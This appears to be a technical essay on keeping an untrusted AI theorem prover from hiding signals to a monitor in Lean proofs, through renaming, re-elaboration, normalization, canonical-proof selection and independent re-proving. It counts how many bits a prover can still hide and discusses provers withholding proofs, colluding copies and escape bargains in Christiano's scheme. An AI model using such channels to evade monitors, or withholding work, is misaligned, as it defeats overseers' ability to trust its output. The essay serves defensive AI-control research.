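Renaming the source text can break a Lean file. The expression `xs.reverse` works because Lean looks for a function called `reverse` among those that belong to lists, so a program that renames the function has to find all such uses. Renaming also leaves the tactics unchanged. The sanitizer can deal with both problems by renaming after elaboration instead of before:

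1. Run the prover's script in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the script's code can do to the rest of the machine.
2. Export the resulting definitions, statements and proof terms, and check them with the kernel.
3. Discard the source.
4. Rename and sort what remains.
5. If the monitor needs a readable script, generate one by fixed rules.

Elaboration removes some free choices that the 43-bit example left out. For instance, a prover can write `List.reverse_reverse` in full or, after a suitable declaration, shorten it to `reverse_reverse`, and both spellings produce the same term. *LeanDojo* (2023), which extracts training data from Lean, explains that the elaborator resolves each short name to a specific lemma before the kernel checks anything.

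Comparator already carries out the first two steps. The company writes a trusted file, Challenge, that states the theorem without proving it. The prover supplies another file, Solution, that states the same theorem and proves it. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results. It checks that everything the theorem's statement refers to is the same in both, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Then it replays the exported Solution through Lean's kernel. The user can also have nanoda, an independent kernel, check it. *Lean Eval*, a benchmark that scores submissions with Comparator, always requires both kernels.

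Comparator's guarantee depends on several assumptions. The company must trust everything that Challenge imports and the files that control the build. It must not have compiled the prover's file beforehand, because code in that file could have altered Challenge. It also must not run Comparator from a privileged account. The sandbox must work, and at least one of the kernels used must be correct.

Even then, Comparator cannot judge a definition that the company left for the prover to fill in. Its documentation gives the example of a challenge to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, is true. The prover can define its answer as the Riemann hypothesis itself and then correctly prove that the hypothesis is true if and only if the answer is. The documentation therefore requires another verifier, possibly a person, to check all such definitions. In the battery example,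 the monitor does this.

Lean FRO developed Comparator for the AIMO competitions, where a judge has to know whether an AI system's proof is genuine. It was built to catch false proofs, and its guarantees don't cover hidden signals. Its sandbox, for example, restricts where the build can write but lets it read the entire file system. The write restriction protects the verdict, but the prover's code could still copy something it reads into the proof term. A sanitizer should therefore run the build in an environment that contains only the artifact, Lean and the trusted library.

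Exporting doesn't remove every name either. *A simple declaration exporter for Lean 4*, which documents an earlier version of the export format, shows how that version represents `let x : Nat := Nat.zero; x`. The final `x` becomes an index, but the export still includes the variable's name, so the sanitizer has to overwrite such names.

An exported term is hard to read. According to *Export format*, external checkers use a pretty printer to turn exported declarations back into readable text. A sanitizer could also generate a script, for example by writing `intro` wherever the term introduces a variable and `exact` wherever it supplies a finished proof. Identical terms would always give identical scripts. The printer must not load any notation that the prover defined, because that would bring the prover's choices back into the text.

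*Export format* notes that the exporter doesn't have to be trusted, because another program checks its output. This is true when the only danger is a false proof. If hidden signals are also a danger, the company has to trust the exporter, the renaming program and the printer, because a kernel would accept a valid proof even if one of them had added or preserved a signal.

### What survives in the term

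How much re-elaboration removes depends on the tactics. These two scripts produce the same term, `List.reverse_reverse xs`:

```lean
example (xs : List Nat) : xs.reverse.reverse = xs := by
  exact List.reverse_reverse xs

example (xs : List Nat) : xs.reverse.reverse = xs := by
  apply List.reverse_reverse
```

The tactic `exact` supplies a complete proof, while `apply` names a lemma and lets Lean work out what to apply it to. Once Lean has worked this out, the resulting proof doesn't show which tactic was used.

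Other tactics do leave a trace in the proof term. The script `rw [List.reverse_reverse]` changes the goal to `xs = xs` and then proves it, and its term contains both steps. The script `simp` uses the same library lemma, but its term proves that the whole statement is equivalent to `True`. Someone who knows Lean can usually tell from the term which of the two tactics the prover used.

Nikolaou and Aryal compared proof terms and found that larger differences also survive. Re-elaboration mainly removes differences in how the prover wrote an argument and leaves most differences in the argument itself.

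### Why a shorter proof is not a unique one

A sanitizer can also remove parts that a proof doesn't need, such as the pair of `.symm` calls that swaps an equation's sides and swaps them back, or an intermediate claim that no later step uses. The prover can add or omit such parts freely.

Tools for cleaning up proofs already exist, though people made them for other reasons. The proof assistant Mizar has utilities that identify premises a step doesn't need. The more recent ImProver uses a language model to make Lean proofs shorter or easier to read, and *ProofOptimizer* (2025) trains language models to simplify proofs without human demonstrations.

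Shortening a proof reduces the room for a hidden signal, but the prover can still influence the result. Suppose a step follows from lemma A alone and also from lemma B alone. If the prover cites both, a utility that tests A first will delete it, because the step works without it, and keep B. If the prover cites only A, the utility will keep A. Neither shortened proof has an unnecessary premise, but the prover has decided which lemma the monitor will read by choosing what to cite.

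The prover's choice of argument causes the same problem on a larger scale. A tool that simplifies Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is unlikely to turn it into Furstenberg's topological proof. The prover can still send a signal by choosing between the two, however much the tool shortens each one, so a large percentage reduction in length is weak evidence that the signal has been removed.

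In principle, the sanitizer could find the shortest possible proof and break ties alphabetically. The result would depend only on the statement and the library, so it couldn't carry a signal. But the sanitizer would have to rule out every shorter candidate, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Practical tools instead start from the prover's proof and improve it, so their output still depends on the prover.

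A language model used to shorten proofs makes free choices of its own, and the kernel can't detect whether they contain a signal. If the company doesn't trust the model, it has only replaced one untrusted author with another. Even with a trustworthy model, a small difference in the original might lead to a different short proof, which would unintentionally pass on the prover's choice.

### From 43 bits to six

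In the 43-bit example, renaming removes the 30 bits in the names, and sorting removes the one bit in the order of the helpers, which leaves 12 bits. If all four available tactics produce the same term at three of the five steps, and each produces a different term at the other two, re-elaboration removes six more bits.

| Choice | Original | After renaming and sorting | After re-elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
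| Names of the two helpers | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Six local names | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the two helpers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tactics for five steps | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| How to divide the argument | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 43 | 12 | 6 |

The number of possible proofs falls from 8.8 trillion to 64. For a prover that picks its usual option nine times out of ten, the entropy falls from about 11 bits to 3.8 after renaming and sorting, and to 1.9 after re-elaboration.

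Six bits are still enough for a fairly reliable cue. With 64 equally likely versions, accidental matches would make the monitor miss only about one in 64 planted errors, and the company could easily attribute those misses to honest mistakes. Even 1.9 bits per lemma would add up to about 940 bits over the battery software's 500 lemmas.

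## Reducing a proof to a single canonical form

After renaming, sorting and re-elaboration, the prover can still choose among 64 versions of its proof about list reversal. A sanitizer could remove the remaining six bits by turning all 64 versions into the same text, called the proof's canonical form. The company would need a rule for which proofs count as the same, and a program that applies it. Logicians were looking for such a rule long before anyone worried about hidden signals in proofs.

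### When two proofs count as the same

In 1900 David Hilbert considered adding a 24th problem to his list of 23 unsolved problems, asking for "criteria of simplicity, or proof of the greatest simplicity of certain proofs". The historian Rüdiger Thiele found it in Hilbert's notebooks almost a century later, and *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) quotes his translation. If every theorem had one simplest proof, a sanitizer could use it as the canonical form. But a theorem usually has many proofs, and *Proof identity for mere mortals* (2014) notes that formal logic makes the problem worse because there are generally infinitely many.

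Around 1970 the logician Dag Prawitz proposed a criterion based on removing detours. Here is a lemma, followed by two proofs that P holds if P and Q both hold:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (k : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨k.right, k.left⟩

example (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : P :=
  h.left

example (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : P :=
  (swap P Q h).right
```

A proof of `P ∧ Q` is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q, and `.left` and `.right` extract the two halves. The first proof takes the left half of `h`. The second uses the lemma to swap the halves and then takes the right half, which is a detour. Normalization removes it in two steps:

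1. Replace the lemma with its own proof, so that `(swap P Q h).right` becomes `⟨h.right, h.left⟩.right`.
2. The term now builds a pair only to take it apart again. The right half of the pair is `h.left`, so the whole term becomes `h.left`.

No further step applies, so the proof is in normal form. The two proofs are now the same, although one used a lemma and the other didn't.

Prawitz conjectured that two formal derivations represent the same proof exactly when steps of this kind, forward or backward, lead from one to the other. Došen explains in *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality* that nobody can formally prove this conjecture, because it connects a formal relation with an informal idea of sameness. Logicians can only test it against their intuitions. Solomon Feferman objected that a proof that first establishes a general statement and then applies it to one case contains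 more information than the same proof without the general statement. Prawitz replied that he regarded a proof as the result of certain operations rather than as a collection of sentences. *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* similarly argues that it would be hard to convince a working mathematician that a short proof with three clever lemmas is the same as an extraordinarily long one without them.

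The battery company doesn't have to settle this dispute. It can treat two proofs as the same whenever it doesn't need the difference between them. If Feferman is right that normalization discards information, then normalization does what a sanitizer is meant to do. But it can also replace a general lemma with a dozen special cases, which are harder for the monitor to review.

Normalization works less well for classical logic, which most mathematicians use, because removing detours in a different order can lead to a different normal form, according to Nikolaou. A sanitizer could always use the same order, but two versions of one argument might still end up as different texts.

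### One theorem, many normal proofs

Even where the order of steps doesn't matter, normalization only merges proofs that differ by detours. Došen discusses a theorem that has two normal proofs:

```lean
example (P : Prop) (h : P ∧ P) : P := h.left
example (P : Prop) (h : P ∧ P) : P := h.right
```

Neither proof contains a detour, so the prover can send one bit by choosing between left and right. A rival criterion by Joachim Lambek also treats the two proofs as different. It generalizes each proof as far as its rules allow and then compares what the results prove. The first generalizes to a proof of P from `P ∧ Q`, and the second to a proof of Q from `P ∧ Q`.

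Other theorems have infinitely many normal proofs. In the next example, `z` is a proof of P and `s` turns any proof of P into another one:

```lean
example (P : Prop) (z : P) (s : P → P) : P := z
example (P : Prop) (z : P) (s : P → P) : P := s z
example (P : Prop) (z : P) (s : P → P) : P := s (s z)
```

The prover can apply `s` any number of times and the proof will still be in normal form. If it is equally likely to choose any of the first 1,024 proofs in this series, the choice carries ten bits. A reader would notice the padding here, but might not in a proof of several thousand lines.

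In some parts of logic, extending the normalization rules with any further general rule about which proofs count as the same makes all proofs of a given conclusion from given assumptions equal. Došen explains that this is true for the part with only "and" and "implies", but he did not know whether it holds for the whole of intuitionistic propositional logic, which also has "or" and "not". Lean's kernel treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, under the rule of proof irrelevance, but that rule doesn't pick out one of them for the monitor to read.

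### How long a normal proof can get

Normalization copies a lemma's proof into every place that uses the lemma. If each of 20 lemmas uses the one before it twice, unfolding them all produces more than a million copies of the first. Lemmas that apply to other lemmas can make a proof grow much faster:

```lean
theorem twice {Q : Prop} (f : Q → Q) : Q → Q :=
  fun q => f (f q)

example (P : Prop) (z : P) (s : P → P) : P :=
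  twice twice twice s z
```

The lemma `twice` turns any step from Q to Q into two such steps in a row. It can also be applied to itself, which turns one step into four. The table shows how many times `s` appears in the normal form.

| Uses of `twice` | Applications of `s` |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits |

Each further use of `twice` raises 2 to the previous number, so the results are towers of twos. This theorem also has the short normal proof `z`, but some theorems have no short normal proof. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems that have short proofs, but whose proofs without lemmas all have a length of at least such a tower. Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut, and its removal cut elimination.

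George Boolos gave a memorable example in *A Curious Inference* (1987). It involves a function f of two positive whole numbers, with three rules:

f(n, 1) = 2

f(1, n + 1) = f(1, n) + 2

f(m + 1, n + 1) = f(m, f(m + 1, n))

The function has f(1, n) = 2n and f(2, n) = 2ⁿ, and f(3, n) is a tower of n twos. By the third rule, f(4, 3) = f(3, 4) = 65,536, so f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. Boolos adds two premises, that the number 1 has some property D and that whenever a number has D, so does the next number. The theorem is that f(5, 5) has D.

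The theorem is obviously true, because every number has D. First-order logic can make statements about all numbers but not about all sets of numbers, so the direct first-order proof has to go from 1 to f(5, 5) one number at a time. According to *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022), Boolos showed that a first-order proof without cuts needs a number of steps comparable to f(5, 5). He also calculated that any proof in a standard first-order system has at least f(4, 4) symbols. Nobody could write down such a proof, because f(4, 4) is far larger than the number of atoms in the universe.

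In second-order logic, which can also make statements about all sets, the proof takes a page or two. It considers the numbers that belong to every set that contains 1 and is closed under adding 1, and shows that applying f to these numbers always gives another number of this kind. *Boolos Curious Inference* divides the argument into fourteen lemmas, each of which the proof assistant Isabelle verifies quickly. Benzmüller and colleagues found that automated provers could find the necessary lemmas once a person had supplied one or two definitions. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) reports that the provers then need only milliseconds.

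Removing every detour from the short proof would turn it into one of the impossibly long ones. A company that accepted only normal proofs would therefore have to reject some theorems that its prover can prove in a page. Boolos designed his example to be extreme, but ordinary proofs also grow. In the Lean part of Nikolaou's study, one proof that the square root of 2 is irrational grew from 154 nodes to 9,673, even though he unfolded only the proof's own lemmas. He considers it infeasible to unfold Mathlib's lemmas as well.

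### Proofs that never reach a normal form

In a logic like Lean's, normalization can also run forever. *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality* (Abel and Coquand, 2019) gives an example in Lean 3.4.2, a proof of a trivial statement that is only a few lines long. The proof uses a cast, which turns a proof of A into a proof of B if A and B are equal. When A and B are the same proposition, Lean drops the cast without examining the proof that they are equal. Abel and Coquand combine the cast with propositional extensionality, an axiom under which equivalent propositions are equal, to build a proof that applies to itself. A few reduction steps lead back to the starting term, so normalization never ends.

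This doesn't let anyone prove a falsehood, and the kernel can usually check a proof without normalizing it. Lean 4 still has the axiom, and all 19 Lean proofs that Nikolaou compared depend on it. Very few proofs that people write would loop this way, but a prover could deliberately write one that does.

A sanitizer that normalizes proofs therefore has to stop after some number of steps. Nikolaou's program reached its limit on Furstenberg's proof about the primes and left it partly reduced. If a sanitizer passed on a partly reduced proof, some of the prover's choices would remain visible. Rejecting all such proofs would be safer, but the prover could then signal by submitting a proof that exceeds the limit, as it can by submitting any broken proof.

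### What happens to the six bits

Nikolaou's measurements give some idea of how much normalization removes in practice. He used a small test kernel, which is simpler than Lean's. Of the five proofs about the primes, the direct version of Euclid's argument and the version that proves a lemma first had the same 78-node normal form, and each of the other three had its own. A choice among five proofs can carry 2.3 bits and a choice among four normal forms can carry 2, so normalization removed only about 0.3 bits.

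The results in Lean were worse. For each of three theorems, Nikolaou wrote two versions of the same argument, and none of the three pairs had a common normal form. Different tactics had produced terms with different structures, and unfolding lemmas did not remove the differences. For one pair, normalization raised a similarity score from 0.04 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. But making two proofs more similar helps a sanitizer little, because a monitor can tell them apart by a single remaining difference. Two of the three pairs relied on exactly the same library theorems, so someone who saw only a list of those theorems could not have told the two versions apart.

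Normalization would also leave some harmless-looking padding in place, such as the redundant pair of `.symm` calls in the list-reversal example. Lean can reduce `.symm` only if the two sides of the equation are equal by computation alone, and for an arbitrary list they aren't.

In the worked example, unfolding the helpers would remove the two bits in the division of the argument if all four divisions were the same argument cut in different places. The four bits in the tactics would disappear only if the terms the tactics produce differed by detours. The sanitizer could remove all six bits or none, and Nikolaou's Lean results suggest that the company shouldn't count on it removing many. A prover that knows how the sanitizer works can also choose versions that stay distinct after rewriting, or use a different argument.

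### Asking for the first proof in the list

The alternative is to select one proof by a fixed rule, such as the shortest proof with ties broken alphabetically. Length is one measure of a proof's simplicity, and *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving* (2018) discusses another, the complexity of individual steps. A sanitizer can use any measure if the company fixes it in advance and no ties remain. Searching through all the candidates is still the hard part.

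In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) proposed leaving this search to the untrusted system without letting it choose the result. He imagined a genie that is far smarter than any human and wants to destroy civilization, but wants even more to be released from its bottle. Even a valid proof from the genie might contain a hidden message that manipulates its readers, so nobody reads it. The genie gives the proof to a filter, which checks it and reports only "yes" or "no".

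For the battery company, the genie would be the prover and the filter would be a proof checker. The company asks whether the prover can find a proof that meets some condition. The filter waits a fixed time, say ten minutes, before reporting whether it has received one, so the prover can't signal through its timing. The prover is rewarded for a "yes" and penalized for a "no". Each question goes to a new copy of the system.

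Suppose that proofs are strings of zeros and ones, and that the shortest ones the prover can find are 101 and 110. The company would ask six questions:

| Can you find a proof that ... | Answer |
|---|---|
| has length 1? | No |
| has length 2? | No |
| has length 3? | Yes |
| has length 3 and begins with 0? | No, so it begins with 1 |
| has length 3 and begins with 10? | Yes |
| has length 3 and begins with 100? | No, so it is 101 |

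The company now has the proof 101 without having read anything the prover wrote. The prover can't fake a "yes", because the filter requires a valid proof. The prover can give a false answer only by withholding a proof it could have found, which incurs the penalty. If it never withholds one, the result depends only on the theorem and the prover's ability, and the prover can't influence which proof comes out. The output is then almost as fixed as in the cryptographic protocols with unique transcripts.

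The result is the shortest proof the prover can find, and a more capable system might find a shorter one. The method also takes about two questions for every bit of the proof. A 1,000-character script has about 8,000 bits, so it would need about 16,000 questions, each of which could take as much work as finding a proof.

Christiano also describes a faster version, which needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. The company first finds the length by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities, which takes 40 questions because a trillion is about 2⁴⁰. It then adds random conditions, each of which rules out about half of all possible strings. If N proofs have the right length, about N/2ᵏ of them meet k conditions, so ten conditions would reduce 1,000 proofs to about one. N can be as large as 2 to the power of a trillion, so the right number of conditions lies between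 zero and a trillion, and the company can find it with another 40 questions. The prover then hands over the whole proof, which the company can read safely because no other proof would have passed.

For the 8,000-bit script, this version would take about 26 questions. It selects a roughly random proof from the valid proofs of the right length, rather than the alphabetically first one. The selected proof still carries no hidden information if the company picks the conditions at random and the prover answers honestly, because the prover cannot influence which proof remains.

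### Whether the systems would answer honestly

This approach depends on each copy preferring its own reward to anything it could achieve by withholding a proof. Several commenters on Christiano's post doubted that the copies would have this preference. They pointed out that the copies could coordinate without communicating, because each knows the others are in the same situation and can predict what they will do. The copies could all settle on the same harmful proof and withhold any others that would prevent the company from arriving at it.

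Christiano first replied that coordination would be possible but pointless, because by the time a copy has to answer, the others can offer it nothing that makes up for the penalty. Each copy does better if all of them answer honestly, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate. He said he could even let the copies talk to each other. The scheme would need systems with suitable goals, such as having a reward button pressed before a punishment button, and he thought such goals would be much easier to build in than human values.

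One commenter suggested that copies with different goals could strike a bargain in which they help a system escape and it serves each of their goals a little. Each copy might value that more than it feared the penalty. Christiano agreed that the scheme would be insecure in that case, and said he needed systems that value a reward now over power later. Another commenter argued that an escaped system might find a way to undo the punishment. A third thought that asking many questions achieved nothing, because copies that decide alike are in effect making a single decision, so the company might as well threaten one system and ask it one question. Christiano replied that a threat works only if the company can recognize a lie. He intended his questions to leave withholding as the only possible lie, so that the company could penalize every "no" without having to recognize a lie.

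He later gave up the scheme. In one note in the post, he concedes that his argument would need a way to prove what a rational agent will do, which nobody has. In a second note, he writes "This scheme doesn't work at all" and refers readers to comments by Wei Dai and cousin_it. When someone later asked him about copies that commit to cooperating before they know which of them will lose by it, he repeated that the scheme fails and said his original problem was too loosely stated to have a clear answer.

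The battery company has even less to rely on than Christiano assumed. It doesn't know the prover's goals, so it can't be sure that any reward would outweigh them. If all the copies share the same weights, they are also likely to choose the same plan. And a withheld proof looks just like an honest failure. Honest failures would be common, since an AI prover that finds a proof on one attempt may miss it on the next. The company could give some of the questions answered "no" to a different system. If that system found a suitable proof, the company would know that the answer was wrong, but not whether it was a lie.

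The fast version is more fragile because a few false answers would make the company stop at too few conditions, and the last copy could then choose among many proofs.

### Proving that no shorter proof exists

The weakness in Christiano's scheme is that only a "yes" comes with evidence. One commenter suggested asking for a proof together with a second proof that no shorter one exists. The filter would check both and print only the first. This is essentially Hilbert's request for a proof of the greatest simplicity. Christiano doubted that anyone could meet this request for an interesting theorem. He expected that a hundred smart people could prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but he didn't expect them to be able to prove that their proof was the shortest.

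In principle, a program can always settle the question by checking every string shorter than the given proof. If none of them proves the theorem, the original is the shortest. The same discussion put the practical limit at around 2⁷⁰ strings. For an average Mathlib proof, at 338 bits after compression, the number of strings would have 102 digits. A cleverer method might rule out most of these strings at once, but nobody knows one that works in general. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked certificates, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. If the claim that a theorem has no proof below a given length always had such a certificate, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

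A later proposal uses interactive proofs to get around this obstacle and repair Christiano's scheme. In these proofs, a powerful prover and a limited verifier exchange many messages, and the verifier chooses its questions using random numbers that the prover can't see. A false claim has only a tiny chance of surviving the exchange. The verifier can check far more this way than with a written certificate, including the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation took. "Which is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs?" is such a question, because a program can try the candidates one at a time, reusing the same memory. Only one answer is correct, and the prover has almost no chance of getting the verifier to accept any other.

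However, the prover's side of the exchange may be impractical. The mathematical result behind the method guarantees that the prover can compute its replies with moderate memory, but not that it can do so in a reasonable time. The known general methods take exponential time, so an AI system that can find a good proof in an hour might be unable to show it is the shortest. The prover can also refuse to answer, or pretend that it can't. It could no longer change which proof the company receives for a given theorem, but it could still influence what the company asks next by choosing which theorems to answer. The proposal describes this as a potentially fatal obstacle, and suggests replacing systems that seem to hold back or fixing the sequence of questions in advance.

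## Replacing the proof with one found independently

The company needs a canonical form only if the monitor has to read some version of the prover's proof. The company could instead discard that proof and give the monitor one from another source, or none. The replacement only has to prove the same statement without depending on anything the prover chose, so it doesn't have to be the shortest proof or the first in any list.

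### Why one proof can stand in for another

Lean suits this approach because of proof irrelevance. According to the Lean Language Reference, any two proofs of the same proposition are "completely interchangeable", and one line is enough to confirm it:

```lean
example (P : Prop) (a b : P) : a = b := rfl
```

Here `a` and `b` are arbitrary proofs of P, and `rfl` establishes that they are equal without examining either. The rule also covers proofs inside other objects. The battery software might store each charge level together with a proof that the level is at most 100:

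```lean
example (x : Nat) (p q : x ≤ 100) :
    (⟨x, p⟩ : { n : Nat // n ≤ 100 }) = ⟨x, q⟩ := rfl
```

Two such pairs are equal if they have the same number, even if their proofs differ, so any theorem about one also holds for the other. Replacing the proof also can't change how the controller runs, because Lean leaves proofs out of compiled code.

Lean also restricts what a definition can extract from a proof. A proof that a safe charging rate exists might rely on the rate 10 or the rate 20, but a program can't look inside the proof to find out which. The axiom of choice can produce a rate from the bare fact that one exists. According to Lean's online textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, choice principles are what erase the distinction between proofs and data. Even then, a different proof would yield the same rate, because Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal.

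Definitions that contain data are another matter:

```lean
def rateA : { r : Nat // r ≤ 50 } := ⟨0, by decide⟩
def rateB : { r : Nat // r ≤ 50 } := ⟨50, by decide⟩
```

Both definitions supply a charging rate and a proof that the rate is at most 50. Lean accepts either, but a controller that used the first would never charge the battery. The company can replace the proofs but not the rates. The same problem arises when people extract programs from constructive proofs, which show that something exists by giving a method for finding it. A constructive proof that every list has a sorted version contains a sorting method, and another proof of the same theorem might contain a much slower one.

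Proof assistants differ in when they treat two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Rocq has a special class of propositions, `SProp`, whose proofs are all interchangeable by computation, but its ordinary propositions lack this property. In *Definitional equality in a Prop*, van der Leer (2024) describes copying some mathematics from Lean's library to UniMath, a library for Rocq. A step that `rfl` proves in Lean failed in UniMath, and he suspected proof irrelevance was the reason.

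Replacement can occasionally fail in Lean too. The tactic `dsimp` uses only equations that hold by `rfl`, and it normally recognizes them by their original proofs, so a script that relies on it may break when one of those proofs is replaced. In rare cases the kernel has to compute with a proof that a recursion terminates, and it can get stuck if that proof is replaced. The company would notice either problem when it rebuilt and rechecked the project.

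### Giving the monitor only a verdict

If the choice of proof makes no difference, the monitor might not need to see the proof. The company could run Comparator and give the monitor the definitions, the statement and the kernel's verdict. In the 43-bit example, all 8.8 trillion proofs lead to the same verdict, so the prover's choice among them gives the monitor no information. The prover can still signal by failing on purpose, but that conveys at most one bit per artifact.

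This would also save the monitor a lot of reading. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) describes AutoOPT, a system that automates research on optimization methods. The Lean proofs for one of its projects total 7,384 lines across 22 files. The Comparator setup fixes ten main theorems and the permitted axioms, and Lean's kernel accepted the project in 155 seconds. A monitor that received only the verdict on the proofs would read just those ten theorems and the definitions behind them.

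However, the monitor could no longer look for attempts to trick the checker. Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past Comparator, and reviewers recognized it as a cheat because they could read it. If they had seen only the verdict, they would have concluded that the conjecture was false.

A proof can also show that a theorem is faulty. If the proof that the charge stays within its limits never uses the equations for the battery, the assumptions may contradict each other. The company could have a tool list the assumptions a proof uses, but the list would depend on the prover's choices. If the prover can use or avoid each of five assumptions, the list can carry up to five bits.

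An independent proof would help with both problems. A false theorem has no genuine proof, so an honest second prover should fail unless it happens to find the same bug. If the assumptions contradict each other, the second prover's proof might well reveal this, and the untrusted prover would have had no influence on how.

### How Isabelle rebuilds proofs

Isabelle users have long relied on Sledgehammer, a tool that discards an untrusted program's proof and finds another. When a user gives it a goal, Sledgehammer selects up to several hundred facts from the library that may be relevant, translates them into a simpler logic, and passes them to external automatic provers such as E and Vampire.

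Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow explain in *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2025) that when an external prover succeeds, Sledgehammer usually throws away the structure of the proof and keeps only the list of facts the proof used. Metis, a smaller prover inside Isabelle, then proves the goal again from those facts, and Isabelle's kernel checks every step. The user therefore doesn't have to trust Sledgehammer or the external prover.

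In one example, Sledgehammer passes 512 facts to E, which finds a proof that uses three of them. Sledgehammer then tries smaller lists and finds that two facts are enough. Metis proves the goal from these two in 23 milliseconds.

Sledgehammer originally rebuilt proofs to catch mistakes. Paulson (2022), in *Sledgehammer*, recalls that the first version translated Isabelle's logic incorrectly, so the tool regularly returned "proofs" that did not work in Isabelle. Developers later corrected the translation, but Sledgehammer still rebuilds each proof. Rebuilding would also remove most of what an untrusted prover could hide in a proof.

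Bartl and colleagues tested the procedure on 5,000 randomly chosen goals from 50 entries in a large archive of Isabelle proofs. Three external provers found proofs for 3,373 of them. The table shows what Isabelle needed to rebuild these proofs.

| What Isabelle used from the external proof | Proofs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| List of facts | 3,128 | 92.7% |
| List of facts and the values to substitute in them | 44 | 1.3% |
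| Outline with intermediate steps | 37 | 1.1% |
| Rebuilding failed | 164 | 4.9% |

Metis could not solve a geometry problem about midpoints from four facts within a second, but took 50 milliseconds when also given the points to substitute for the variables. The failure rate is probably lower in normal use, because Sledgehammer then also tries methods other than Metis.

These high rates apply only to goals that an automatic prover had already solved. A strong AI system is useful because it can prove theorems that such tools can't, and a list of facts may not be enough to rebuild a long argument.

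### What each hint gives away

A hint is anything from the original proof that the company passes to whoever proves the theorem again. Let L be the hint and B the new proof. Suppose the second prover otherwise sees only the public problem S, and makes its own random choices independently of the message M and the shared key K. The message can then reach the new proof only through the hint, and so

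I(M;B|S,K) ≤ H(L|S)

Even if the new proof is a thousand lines long, it can't carry more of the prover's message than the hint did. The table orders hints by how much they usually help.

| Hint | What it could carry in general | In the 43-bit example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 bits |
| Premise list | 17 bits for two facts out of 512 | 0 to 6 bits |
| Statements of the helper lemmas | More with every lemma and every line | 2 bits |
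| Full outline | Nearly everything that re-elaboration leaves | Up to 6 bits |

The last column assumes that the company has already renamed, sorted and re-elaborated the proof, which leaves 64 possible versions. The helper statements then reveal only which of four ways the prover used to divide the argument. A premise list would carry no signal if all 64 versions relied on the same library facts. This can happen, since two of Nikolaou's three pairs of Lean proofs cited exactly the same library theorems.

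A premise list could carry far more information in a large library. In *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025) collected 265,348 premises from Lean's main libraries, of which about 12 were relevant to an average goal. If every set of 12 were possible, the choice would carry about 187 bits. The prover has less freedom than that because the list must be sufficient for a proof, but it can add premises that the proof doesn't need. Irrelevant premises hinder automatic provers much less than missing ones do, and four superfluous premises could carry about 67 bits. Sledgehammer tries shorter lists, which would remove this padding but not the choice between two minimal lists.

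Lemma statements help more with long arguments because they break the work into smaller steps. The prover can also add true but unnecessary lemmas, so the company should delete any that the new proof doesn't use.

At the far end of the scale, the second program only fills in small gaps. Dale Miller's proof certificates can leave out details, which the checker recovers by a limited search. Whoever writes the certificate can decide how much to leave out. Isabelle can also replay detailed certificates from SMT solvers, automatic provers for problems that combine logic with subjects such as arithmetic. Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues (2025) extended this method to the solver cvc5.

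Replaying a detailed certificate is fast and reliable. *Lean-SMT* (2025) reports that, in a test on problems generated by Sledgehammer, its tool replayed 98 percent of the proofs in less than a second each and the rest in less than five seconds. But the tool follows the solver's steps, so it preserves many of the choices that a sanitizer is supposed to remove.

The company can safely use generous hints if it never shows the new proof to the monitor. It could give a trusted prover the full outline of the original proof, use the new proof only to confirm that the theorem holds, and send the monitor only the theorem's statement and the verdict. The untrusted prover could then influence only whether the trusted prover's attempt succeeds.

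### How much a trusted prover can prove again

If the company had a trusted AI system as capable as the first prover, it would use that system from the start, so the second prover will usually be weaker. A conventional automatic prover is the easiest kind to trust because it follows a published search procedure and has no goals.

Zhu and colleagues built LeanHammer, a tool for Lean that works much like Sledgehammer. They tested it with three kinds of help on 500 theorems from Mathlib and on theorems from six other Lean projects.

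| Premises supplied | Mathlib | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 14.9% |
| Chosen by a trained selector | 30.1% | 20.7% |
| Taken from the original proof | 41.0% | 26.1% |

The selector is a small language model that looks for premises resembling the goal. It isn't given the original proof, so its list can't contain a signal from the prover, provided that nobody trained the selector on the prover's work. In both columns, its premises gave about half the improvement that the original premises did. So the company could get much of the benefit of a premise list without taking one from the prover.

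The battery software is more like the other projects than like Mathlib, because most of its definitions are new. With the original premises, LeanHammer proved 40 percent of the theorems in one of those projects and 7 percent in another. Zhu and colleagues also found that LeanHammer fails on problems that require induction, which means proving a statement for one step and then showing that it carries over to the next. Proving the battery's main guarantee probably requires induction, because the charge must stay within its limits at every moment.

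Newer tools do better when they receive the original premises. In *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*, Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026) connected Lean to Vampire and tested the resulting tool, Vampire-Hammer, on 196,083 Mathlib theorems, with a limit of ten seconds per attempt. Vampire-Hammer proved 49 percent of the theorems, and 64 percent were proved by at least one of the six tools compared.

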